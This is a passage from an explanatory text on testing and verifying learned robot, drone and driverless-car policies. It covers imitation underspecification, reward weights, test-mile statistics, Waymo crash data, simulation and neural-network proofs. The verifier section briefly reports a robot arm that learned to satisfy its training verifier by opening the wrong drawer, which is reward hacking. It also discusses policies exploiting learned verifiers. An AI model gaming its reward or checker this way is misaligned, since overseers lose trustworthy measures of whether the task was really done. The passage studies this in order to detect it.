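Models like these learn mainly by imitation, with an objective that measures only how well the policy matches its recordings. If the soup tin stands in the same place in every recording of "pick up the soup", then "go to the tin" and "go to that place" match the recordings equally well, which is a case of underspecification. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) expresses this with entropy. In the paper's training data, the instruction alone leaves almost zero bits of uncertainty about which familiar task to perform, and in most of the task sets the scene alone does too, so the policy never needs to combine the two.

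Some policies hardly need the instruction. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained with the instructions hidden succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for a model that received them. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) describes a policy that picked up the salad dressing even when the instruction was a string of random letters. When the researchers removed it, the arm grasped at the air where the dressing usually stood.

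Chen and colleagues ran 381 trials of π0.5 with changed scenes or instructions. The arm carried out a behaviour from training in 69% of them and did roughly what the change required in 27%. In the other 4%, its movement became incoherent. In nine trials, they swapped the target with another object and also shifted that object from the target's old place. Every time, the arm followed the wrong object to its shifted position, so it was still using its camera to guide a competent grasp and not just replaying recorded movements.

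The remedy was to use demonstrations that distinguished between the possible goals. After 400 demonstrations in a single layout, a real robot arm reached objects in new positions in 3 of 40 trials. After 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts, in which the same instruction required different movements, it succeeded in 30. Training on matched pairs of these demonstrations raised the number of successes to 35.

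### Several aims in one number

A request to drive somebody home leaves a lot unsaid, unlike an instruction to open a drawer, which specifies one result. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists some of what matters in a good drive, including progress, avoiding collisions, obeying the law, fuel use, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car. Reinforcement learning needs a single number, so designers usually give each aim a weight and add them together. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), for example, uses a weighted sum of safety, rule compliance, progress and comfort.

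Suppose a car is behind a stopped delivery truck and can either wait for 60 seconds or cross a solid line to get past. The numbers below are invented. Each penalty is a quantity multiplied by its weight, and the car picks the action with the lower total penalty.

| Aim | Quantity | Weight | Cost of waiting | Cost of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | seconds of delay | 0.1 | 60 × 0.1 = 6 | 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 |
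| Safety | crash risk in millionths | 2 | 0 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| Law | line crossings | 4 | 0 | 1 × 4 = 4 |
| Comfort | sharp turns | 0.5 | 0 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Total | | | 6 | 7 |

With the weight for law at 4, the car waits. If engineers reduce that weight to 2, the penalty for passing is 5 and the car crosses the line. The address, the street and the truck are the same, but "drive me home" now allows crossing the line, which it previously ruled out.

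The change doesn't affect the car's behaviour in most scenes. With the old weights the car passes if it expects to wait more than 70 seconds, and with the new ones if it expects to wait more than 50, so a test with a 30-second or two-minute delay would show no difference. The weights also contain judgements that nobody may have made deliberately. In this example, the penalty is 2 million for a crash that is certain to happen and 0.1 for each second of delay, so a crash counts as much as about 230 days of delay.

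Published reward functions have contained much worse trade-offs. Knox and colleagues examined nine from research on driving, and seven gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove acceptably. Mild penalties can help early in training, when a policy that loses too much for each collision may learn not to move at all. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the driving improves.

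Sisask and colleagues deliberately varied the weights to fill their simulation with different kinds of driver. Each vehicle received its own weights as an input to the shared network. Every vehicle gained 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint, but lost between 0 and 2 points for a collision at 10 metres per second, depending on its collision weight. A vehicle with a collision weight of 0.1 lost only 0.2 points, so it still came out ahead if crashing got it to the next waypoint. Pairs of vehicles that both had collision weights below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. Raising the weight for hitting the edge of the road above 0.25 made no further difference to how often vehicles hit it.

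*CounterPlay* (2026) notes that Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system, used the same technique, which lets one policy drive cautiously or assertively on demand. The policy's balance of aims can therefore change while its parameters stay frozen.

Companies adjust this balance in real cars too. In late 2025, passengers noticed that Waymo's cars hesitated less, passed closer to obstacles and overtook sooner. Waymo confirmed that it had reprogrammed the cars to be more assertive, according to electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025). Futurism reports that Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, described the aim as making the cars "confidently assertive". The remedies that Waymo later filed with NHTSA for construction zones and school buses also changed priorities. A model trained end to end may have no explicit table of weights, but when engineers train it on preferences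 between driving styles, those preferences set the balance instead.

### Where the goal does hold

There is a good case that this problem matters less in practice than in experiments designed to expose it. When engineers can measure exactly what they want, the objective and the intended goal are almost the same. When the reward was for actually completing the task, Luo and colleagues' arm did not learn to open the wrong drawer more often. In drone racing, a computer can check whether the drone passed every gate and how long it took. The crashes of Swift and the Delft drone don't suggest that either had learned a goal other than flying a fast lap.

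Most of the failures in Sisask and colleagues' driving simulations were also failures of skill. Of 56 failures in tests based on recorded traffic, about 70% were errors such as clipping the edge of the road, leaving too little room or hitting a vehicle that braked. Another 20% happened because the simulation made a vehicle appear in front of the car or inside it. Real driverless cars have a good record on crashes, the measure that matters most to many people. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four US cities, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). That would be hard to achieve if the cars often pursued the wrong goal in a dangerous way. But crash counts are a poor measure of the other aims, since a car that rolls slowly through a stop sign usually doesn't crash.

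A goal can appear to hold only because nothing has tested it. When the objects stood in their usual places, π0.5 reached the right one in 199 of 200 attempts, even with the direct route from instruction to arm blocked. Going to the object also meant going to its usual place, so these successes cannot show which of the two the unmodified policy would follow.

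## What testing can show

A robot that has succeeded in every trial so far may still fail in the next one, and a short calculation shows how often that could happen. Suppose that it fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which is small if p is large. Statisticians usually rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

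(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

A run of n trials without a failure therefore gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95% means that if the true rate were above this limit, such a run would occur less than one time in 20.

If a robot arm picks up a cup in all 20 trials, the exact lower limit on its success rate, at 95% confidence, is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%, so it may still drop one cup in eight.

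The same arithmetic applies to how a robot does its task. If a drone passes an obstacle on the left in all 20 test flights, it may still pass on the right in up to 14% of flights. Someone who wants to stand on the right with a risk below 1% needs to see about 300 flights, all passing on the left.

These limits hold only if the trials resemble the robot's later use. Two hundred trials with the soup tin in its usual place give almost no evidence of how the robot will handle a tin that has moved. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability, made a similar point about road tests. The inference from tests to later use assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes.

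### Deaths per mile and failures per flight hour

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Injuries and crashes are more common, so clean runs of 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles would be enough to match the human rates for those.

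One death during the test raises the required distance. If m is the expected number of deaths, the probability of at most one is (1 + m)·exp(−m), which falls to 5% at m = 4.74. The fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles to reach that value.

Showing that driverless cars are better than people takes longer still. Let H be the human death rate and A the fraction by which the cars improve on it. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, Kalra and Paddock's formula comes to

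n = (1 − A) × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (A² × H)

This is about 11 billion miles with A = 0.2 but only about 1.1 billion with A = 0.5, because a larger difference is much easier to detect. The human rate also changes over time, and was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that nobody could drive enough test miles before releasing self-driving cars. Fleets have since grown, and Waymo's cars covered roughly 4 million miles a week in spring 2026. At that rate, 275 million miles would take about 16 months and 11 billion would take about 50 years. But Waymo's cars drive these miles after release, with passengers and other road users already exposed to the risk, so the original conclusion still holds.

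Aviation has a stricter target, often stated as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Under the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying without a break about 340 years.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines an even harder requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. Software with that failure rate fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Ten thousand copies running together would take about 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate of the rate.

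Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. A learned flight controller has the same problem as a hand-written one, but engineers have fewer ways to inspect it.

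### Waymo's crash record

The largest body of evidence on a learned robot in public use comes from Waymo, which reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Over those miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

Waymo uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires to count every crash of its own in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo weights this benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%.

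| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's rate is similar in every city, but the human benchmark is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how well Waymo has estimated the benchmark. An error in the benchmark could change a city's figure by many percentage points, but human drivers would have to be about five times safer than Waymo estimates for the overall advantage to disappear.

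Outsiders can check Waymo's safety figures because the company publishes the data. For a long time few did, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) then analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's figure.

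The 68% reduction that IIHS found in all police-reportable crashes is an average across cities. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, though it had driven few miles there. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo discloses its driverless mileage, so these results are not evidence about driverless cars in general.

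The types of crash also fit the claim that the cars drive well. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404. The reduction is smallest, at 48%, for rear-end crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Unexpected braking by the Waymo might have contributed to some of the 19 in which it was moving or giving way, but not to the 24 in which it was stationary at a stop sign or red light.

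Deaths are so rare that Waymo acknowledges it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately. Its figures imply only about three crashes with a serious injury or death, against 58 for the benchmark. An organisation called Impact NYC has claimed that Waymo's rate of such crashes is significantly higher than that of New York's existing taxis and hire cars. Miller (2026) rejects this claim. It could be right only if the New York drivers were far safer than those in Waymo's benchmark, or if the two sides were counting different things.

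### The software changed along the way

After the school-bus violations, Koopman objected that different software had driven the earlier safe miles. His objection applies to the whole record. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the same point to Sataua. The 3/n rule has the same limitation because it assumes one fixed p.

Waymo gives three reasons for combining crash data from different software releases. Its fleet has grown so quickly that recent miles make up most of the total. Splitting the record by release would leave too few crashes in each part to compare reliably. Researchers also routinely pool different versions of a technology, and even different manufacturers, when studying features such as automatic emergency braking. To judge whether a new release is safe, Waymo relies on its internal tests and safety case, not on the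 crash record.

Under the second answer, the objection is still partly right, because the crash record cannot show that any single release is safe. But Waymo's successive reports allow a rough check of recent releases. Waymo (2026) reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes for the first 220 million miles, driven through March. The two totals overlap, so the matching percentages alone prove little. Subtracting the earlier total from the later one isolates the 51 million miles driven from April to June.

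At the average benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the full distance and 830 over the first 220 million miles, so about 194 over the last 51 million. Waymo had about 183 in total. The 82% reduction for the first 220 million miles is a rounded figure, between 81.5% and 82.5%, so 145 to 154 of Waymo's crashes happened in those miles. That leaves 29 to 38 for the last three months, a reduction of roughly 80% to 85%. The newer software therefore seems to have been about as safe as the older software, on average and on ordinary streets.

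*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal method for deciding how much old evidence should count after a change. In one example, a car has driven through the winter without a failure and is about to drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios in each season. Many sets of detailed beliefs fit those two statements, so the method calculates the result for all of them and gives the least favourable.

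In this example, the car had already completed 200 summer scenarios. After it also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure, the assessor's confidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 summer scenarios rose from 84% to 90%. About 120 more summer scenarios without a failure would have had the same effect. More winter driving would add little, because the doubt about whether the seasons are comparable would remain. The paper leaves software updates to future work. The 90% would be hard to justify for updates, since an update can make a car better on average but worse at handling school buses.

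### Few crashes, strange conduct

A fleet can have a low average crash rate and still behave badly in a particular scene, because rare scenes contribute very little to the average. Suppose a car meets a certain kind of road closure once every 50,000 miles, mishandles one in ten, and injures somebody in one of every hundred it mishandles. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would mishandle about 540 closures and injure people in about five of them. Eliminating the fault would raise the 82% reduction by only about half a percentage point.

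The real cases affected the crash statistics even less. Waymo knew of no collisions from its school-bus fault, so the fault did not add to its crash count. The construction-zone entries that led California to bar Waymo's cars from freeways also caused no collisions, and Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. As Quartz (2026) notes, the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. They also drive only in cities with little snow.

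In an online exchange, Koopman calls Waymo's claims overstated and expects people to compare robotaxis with human drivers one incident at a time. He concedes that this is not ideal on purely utilitarian grounds but thinks society will demand it. Average performance is still the better guide to whether replacing human drivers reduces injuries. But a road worker can't use it to predict what the next car will do at traffic cones, and a regulator concerned with that behaviour needs a test that includes them.

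### Choosing the scenes to test

In scenario testing, engineers start with a description, such as "another car cuts in", and turn it into ranges, perhaps a gap of 5 to 50 metres and a speed difference of 0 to 15 metres per second. They then pick specific values and run each combination in a simulator, on a closed track or on a road. A car may need months of ordinary driving to encounter a dangerous cut-in that a simulator can produce at once.

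Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that passing a large number of chosen scenarios does not give a failure rate. The rate depends on how often each scenario occurs in use:

failure rate = Σ (frequency of scenario × probability of failure in it)

A company's 99% pass rate on test scenarios does not show how safe its driving system is, because it does not account for how often each scenario occurs on the road. The system is dangerous if the failed 1% occur daily, but may be very safe if they occur once a century. It is also unclear when to stop testing, since continuous quantities such as distance and speed can be combined in infinitely many ways.

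Searching for difficult scenes can also direct effort to faults that rarely cause failures. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM programs in which more than 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing a hundred of these prevents one failure every 50 years, while fixing a single bug that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. Ordinary driving tends to reveal the most frequently triggered faults first. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither ordinary driving nor searching for difficult scenes is better in all conditions.

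Real crashes are another source of scenarios. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, then simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results are strong evidence that the cars avoid fatal mistakes that people make, but this method cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, because human crash records don't contain them.

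### Making rare dangers common

Simulation can also estimate a real failure rate quickly if engineers make dangerous events more frequent and then correct for having done so. This is called importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of a scene x on real roads and q(x) its probability in the simulator. After n simulated encounters, the estimated crash rate is

(1/n) × Σ p(x)/q(x), summed over the encounters that end in a crash

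Suppose that a sudden cut-in happens in one of every million real encounters and that the car crashes in 10% of cut-ins. Engineers who simulated ordinary traffic would need a billion encounters to see 100 crashes. If they make the cut-in happen once in every 100 encounters, they need only 100,000 encounters, which is 10,000 times fewer. They then count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash, which gives the correct rate of one crash per 10 million encounters.

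It is hard to know which manoeuvres to make more frequent, and when. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng and colleagues trained the surrounding vehicles to work this out. Few moments of driving are dangerous, so ordinary reinforcement learning has very little to learn from. The researchers removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. The trained vehicles drove normally most of the time and made a hostile move when it was most likely to expose a weakness.

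Feng and colleagues then drove a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks while a computer added the simulated vehicles to what the car sensed. They reported that this method estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have.

A speed-up of 1,000 would reduce the 275 million miles to 275,000, and a speed-up of 100,000 would reduce them to 2,750. But the estimate is only as accurate as p(x), the frequencies that the engineers assume for real roads. The search is also limited to events that the simulator can produce. If simulated vehicles can cut in and brake but no patrol car ever weaves across the lanes to hold back traffic, the search can't show how the car being tested would respond to that manoeuvre.

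### From the simulator to the world

Simulators also get physics and sensor readings wrong. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for catching space debris. Its engineers wrote 20 requirements, including where the gripper should touch the object and with how much force. Some requirements appeared to hold in simulation, but the limits of the hardware interfered with meeting them on a physical test rig.

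A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. *No Free Checker*, a September 2026 survey by Wan, Yue and colleagues, describes a method called SureSim that repeats some simulated trials on the real robot and shifts the simulated result by the average difference between the paired results.

A simulator has to be right about individual trials to save much real testing. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated trials. Engineers then run the same 50 trials in simulation and on the real robot, and the policy succeeds in 44 of the simulated trials and 37 of the real ones. Subtracting the difference of 14 percentage points from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 76% for real trials. If the simulator was wrong in only seven of the 50 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, compared with 12 for the 50 real trials alone. If it was wrong in 11, with nine false successes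 and two false failures, the margin is also about 12 points, so the 1,000 simulated trials have not made the estimate more precise.

### Testing a policy inside a generated video

Building a conventional simulator for every kitchen or warehouse is slow, so researchers have begun to use learned video simulators, also called world models. A world model is a network that predicts the next camera images from the current image and the robot's next action. The policy reacts to these predicted images as if they came from its camera, which produces a video of a simulated attempt. This comes close to a direct forecast of how the robot would act, since the video shows the route the arm would take as well as whether it would succeed.

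VeoEval, one of the systems that Wan and colleagues cover, runs policies inside a simulator based on Google's Veo video model. The tests include ordinary scenes, unfamiliar scenes and scenes designed to provoke dangerous behaviour, and a person judges each video. WorldEval, which uses a vision-language model as the judge, has ranked four policies.

Such a forecast can be wrong because the world model shows the gripper closing on a cup that it would really have knocked over, or because the judge misreads the video. Wan and colleagues use the term "outcome preservation" for the requirement that a generated attempt end in the same success or failure as the real one would have. The GE-Sim 2.0 paper tested the judge by giving it both real and generated videos of the same tasks. The judge's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real and generated videos, which the paper attributes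 to visual faults in the generated ones. Nobody had measured the WorldEval judge's error on generated video, so WorldEval's ranking is harder to trust.

### Which of two policies is better

Engineers often need to know only whether a new policy is better than the old one, but even this takes more trials than many robot experiments include. Suppose the new policy succeeds in 14 of 20 trials and the old one in 10 of 20. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 30, so the new policy could be worse. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%, engineers need about 90 trials of each policy.

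Checking the results along the way and stopping once the difference looks convincing raises the chance of a false alarm. If two policies are equally good and engineers check five times at even intervals, that chance rises from 5% to about 14%. Sequential tests keep the total chance at 5% by setting a stricter threshold for each check. Engineers can then stop early when one policy is clearly better and spend more trials on close cases.

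Operators can also bias a comparison by placing objects a little more favourably for the policy they prefer. RoboArena, another project in the survey, avoids this with double-blind trials, in which people compare two policies without knowing which is which. It has combined more than 600 such comparisons into a ranking.

A success rate also leaves out most of how a policy behaves. One evaluation, PhAIL, reports the full distribution of times four policies took to succeed, which would reveal a policy that is usually quick but occasionally gets stuck. Other benchmarks check separately whether the robot broke a safety rule while completing its task. Wan and colleagues report that, across these benchmarks, policies that complete more tasks are not safer.

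### Cheaper checks are harder to trust

Every test needs a way to decide whether the robot did well, which Wan and colleagues call a verifier. They compared about 150 verifiers by the resources they need and by how much a high score reveals about the task. The most direct verifier is a person watching the robot, which is slow and expensive. Written rules, such as a program that checks whether the drawer is open, are easy to apply but can accept a run that met the rule but failed the task. Trained models can score thousands of videos, though they may be less accurate on videos unlike those they were trained on. The policy's own uncertainty needs the fewest resources because the computer has already calculated it, but a policy can have low uncertainty and still be wrong. In general, verifiers that need fewer resources give weaker evidence that the robot did the task well.

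The problem gets worse when engineers train a policy on the same verifier that later grades it, as with the robot arm that learned to open the wrong drawer. Even if the verifier's grades matched people's judgments on ordinary attempts, they may not match on the attempts the new policy makes.

Wan and colleagues propose using a panel of verifiers that played no part in the training to score the policy before and after it is trained. If the training verifier's score rises by 20 points and the panel's by 5, the panel's scores support only a quarter of the improvement. Robotics does not yet have a shared benchmark for measuring how easily a policy can exploit a learned verifier.

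Corrections such as SureSim's have a similar weakness. The average difference between simulator and robot depends on what the policy does, so engineers who retrain the policy have to measure that difference again with new trials on the real robot.

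## Mathematical proofs about learned controllers

A test shows what a policy does with the inputs it received, and there are always other inputs in between. "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969, as Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues recall in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots* (2025). But a frozen network is a fixed formula, so engineers can also use mathematics to establish what it does for every input in a region, including those that nobody has tried. The statement to prove usually has the form

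for every input x in the region X, the output f(x) is in the set Y

For a drone, X might be all situations in which another aircraft approaches from straight ahead, and Y all outputs that tell the drone to turn. A proof tool either proves the statement, finds a counterexample (an input in X whose output is outside Y) or runs out of time. Unlike the 3/n rule, a proof does not depend on how often each input occurs. But it covers only the network's output, not what happens to the drone afterwards.

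### A proof by hand

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, which is max(0, z) for a sum z. Take a network with two such units:

y = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x)

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and engineers need to show that y never exceeds 0.6. The simplest method works out a range for each part. Since x − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the first unit returns something between 0 and 0.5. The same is true of the second, so y lies between 0 and 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the requirement. Adding the two ranges allows for both units returning 0.5 at once, but the first does so only when x is 1 and the second only when x is 0.

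Splitting the problem into two cases restores it:

if x ≥ 0.5, then y = (x − 0.5) + 0, which lies between 0 and 0.5

if x ≤ 0.5, then y = 0 + (0.5 − x), which lies between 0 and 0.5

So y never exceeds 0.5, and the requirement holds. Checking every case becomes harder in larger networks, because each unit can be on or off and each extra unit can therefore double the number of cases. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 units have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

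Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete, partly by showing that ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. For example, if a, b and c are each 0 or 1, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. A tool that was fast on every network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

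Many networks are easier than the worst case, because better bounds make most of the splitting unnecessary. For z between −0.5 and 0.5, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line 0.5z + 0.25. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ 0.5(x − 0.5) + 0.25 + 0.5(0.5 − x) + 0.25 = 0.5

The x cancels out, which gives the exact limit without any splitting. In larger networks, the limits from such lines are somewhat loose, so the leading tools combine the lines with splitting.

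### ACAS Xu

The best-known proofs of this kind concern an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It gives one of five pieces of advice: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers computed the advice in advance by dynamic programming, a form of optimisation, and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes.

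That was a lot of memory for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. This is imitation learning with a table as the demonstrator. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each has 300 ReLU units in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores, one for each possible piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

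Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but the networks also give advice in all the situations between the simulated ones. Katz and colleagues so built a proof tool, Reluplex, which extends a standard method for solving sets of linear constraints. While searching for a counterexample, Reluplex temporarily allows a unit's output not to match its input. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Often, after Reluplex had split about a tenth of the units, the bounds on the units' values determined whether each of the others was on or off.

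Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder close and straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | proved |
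| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
| 6 and 10. Distant intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 each | proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved |

For property 8, Reluplex found an input for which the network's advice contradicted the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this fault, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 2 failed far more often, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong tendency to repeat their previous advice, so the requirement itself was wrong.

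Property 5 is an example of process predictability. It lets anyone predict that this network will advise a strong right turn whenever an intruder is between 250 and 400 feet away and within stated ranges of angle and speed.

Reluplex needed about 50 hours to prove property 6. Tools soon became much faster, and *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) reports speed-ups of up to 5,000 times over Reluplex. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools in that year's annual competition settled all 186 ACAS Xu test cases. One of the three needed 8.4 seconds for property 6. Property 7 also appears to be false, judging by the order of the test cases, and the fastest tool found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds.

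### What the tools could handle by 2026

Eight teams took part in the competition in 2025, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and the 2026 results cover 13 tools. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 test cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second and gave no wrong answers. Researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding assistant Claude Code.

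These are α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks closest to robotics and vision:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | advice is right throughout a region | 139 proved, 47 refuted |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | output stays close to a simple formula | 59 proved, 1 refuted |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | label survives small changes to one or more pixels | 18 proved |
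| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel value | 123 proved, 77 open |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | label survives small changes to every pixel | 36 refuted, 9 open |
| Indoor object classifiers (MetaRoom) | 0.5–7.4 million | label survives a tiny camera movement | 93 proved, 6 refuted, 1 open |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, yet α,β-CROWN proved every property in its set. No tool proved anything about the far smaller traffic-sign classifiers. The traffic-sign results are still useful because they show that a classifier with 96% accuracy on German road signs can misread a sign after a slight change to the image. The vision transformers belong to the same family of networks as the models in the newest driverless cars, but they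 had to be made unusually small so that the tools could analyse them.

Proof tools are programs and can have bugs. One tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 wrong or unsupported answers in the main track, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Another, Act, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties, many more than any competitor. Nobody has produced a counterexample to any of these, but Act gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other networks, so the result is somewhat uncertain.

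Rounding also causes disagreements between tools. On 50 properties of an adaptive cruise control network, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools found 17 counterexamples, so at least one property must have both a "proof" and a "counterexample". None of the three tools lost points, presumably because the organisers allow a tolerance of 0.0001 for rounding in the network's output. In the longer term, the organisers want every tool to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

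### From one decision to a whole flight

Property 3 guarantees that a drone receives advice to turn when another aircraft comes straight at it at close range. It does not guarantee that the two will miss each other, because that depends on how fast the drone turns and what the system advises a second later.

Closed-loop reachability analyses the network together with the robot's physics. A verification tool starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions within a metre of a certain point. It bounds the actions the network could choose from any state in that set, uses the robot's physics to bound the states that could follow one step later, and repeats the process. If none of these sets contains a collision, no path from the starting set leads to one in the period covered.

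The calculated bounds tend to grow. Suppose a drone is x metres above its set height and the network's correction is always −0.5x. The next error is x − 0.5x, so the error halves at every step. A simple tool that starts with x between −1 and 1 calculates that the correction lies between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds the two ranges, which puts the next error between −1.5 and 1.5. This range includes the case where a drone that is already too high climbs further, which the network would never cause. The range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it extends 58 metres in each direction, although the drone is within a millimetre of its set height.

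Better tools limit this growth by tracking how the action depends on the state, or by dividing the starting set into small pieces. They can't remove all of it, because wind adds uncertainty at every step, and if the network would turn left in one part of a set and right in another, the tool has to follow both. Dividing the set also takes a lot of computation. Bak and Tran (2022) report in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that an analysis of a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, with both aircraft at fixed speeds, needed 74 million pieces and 227 hours of processor time.

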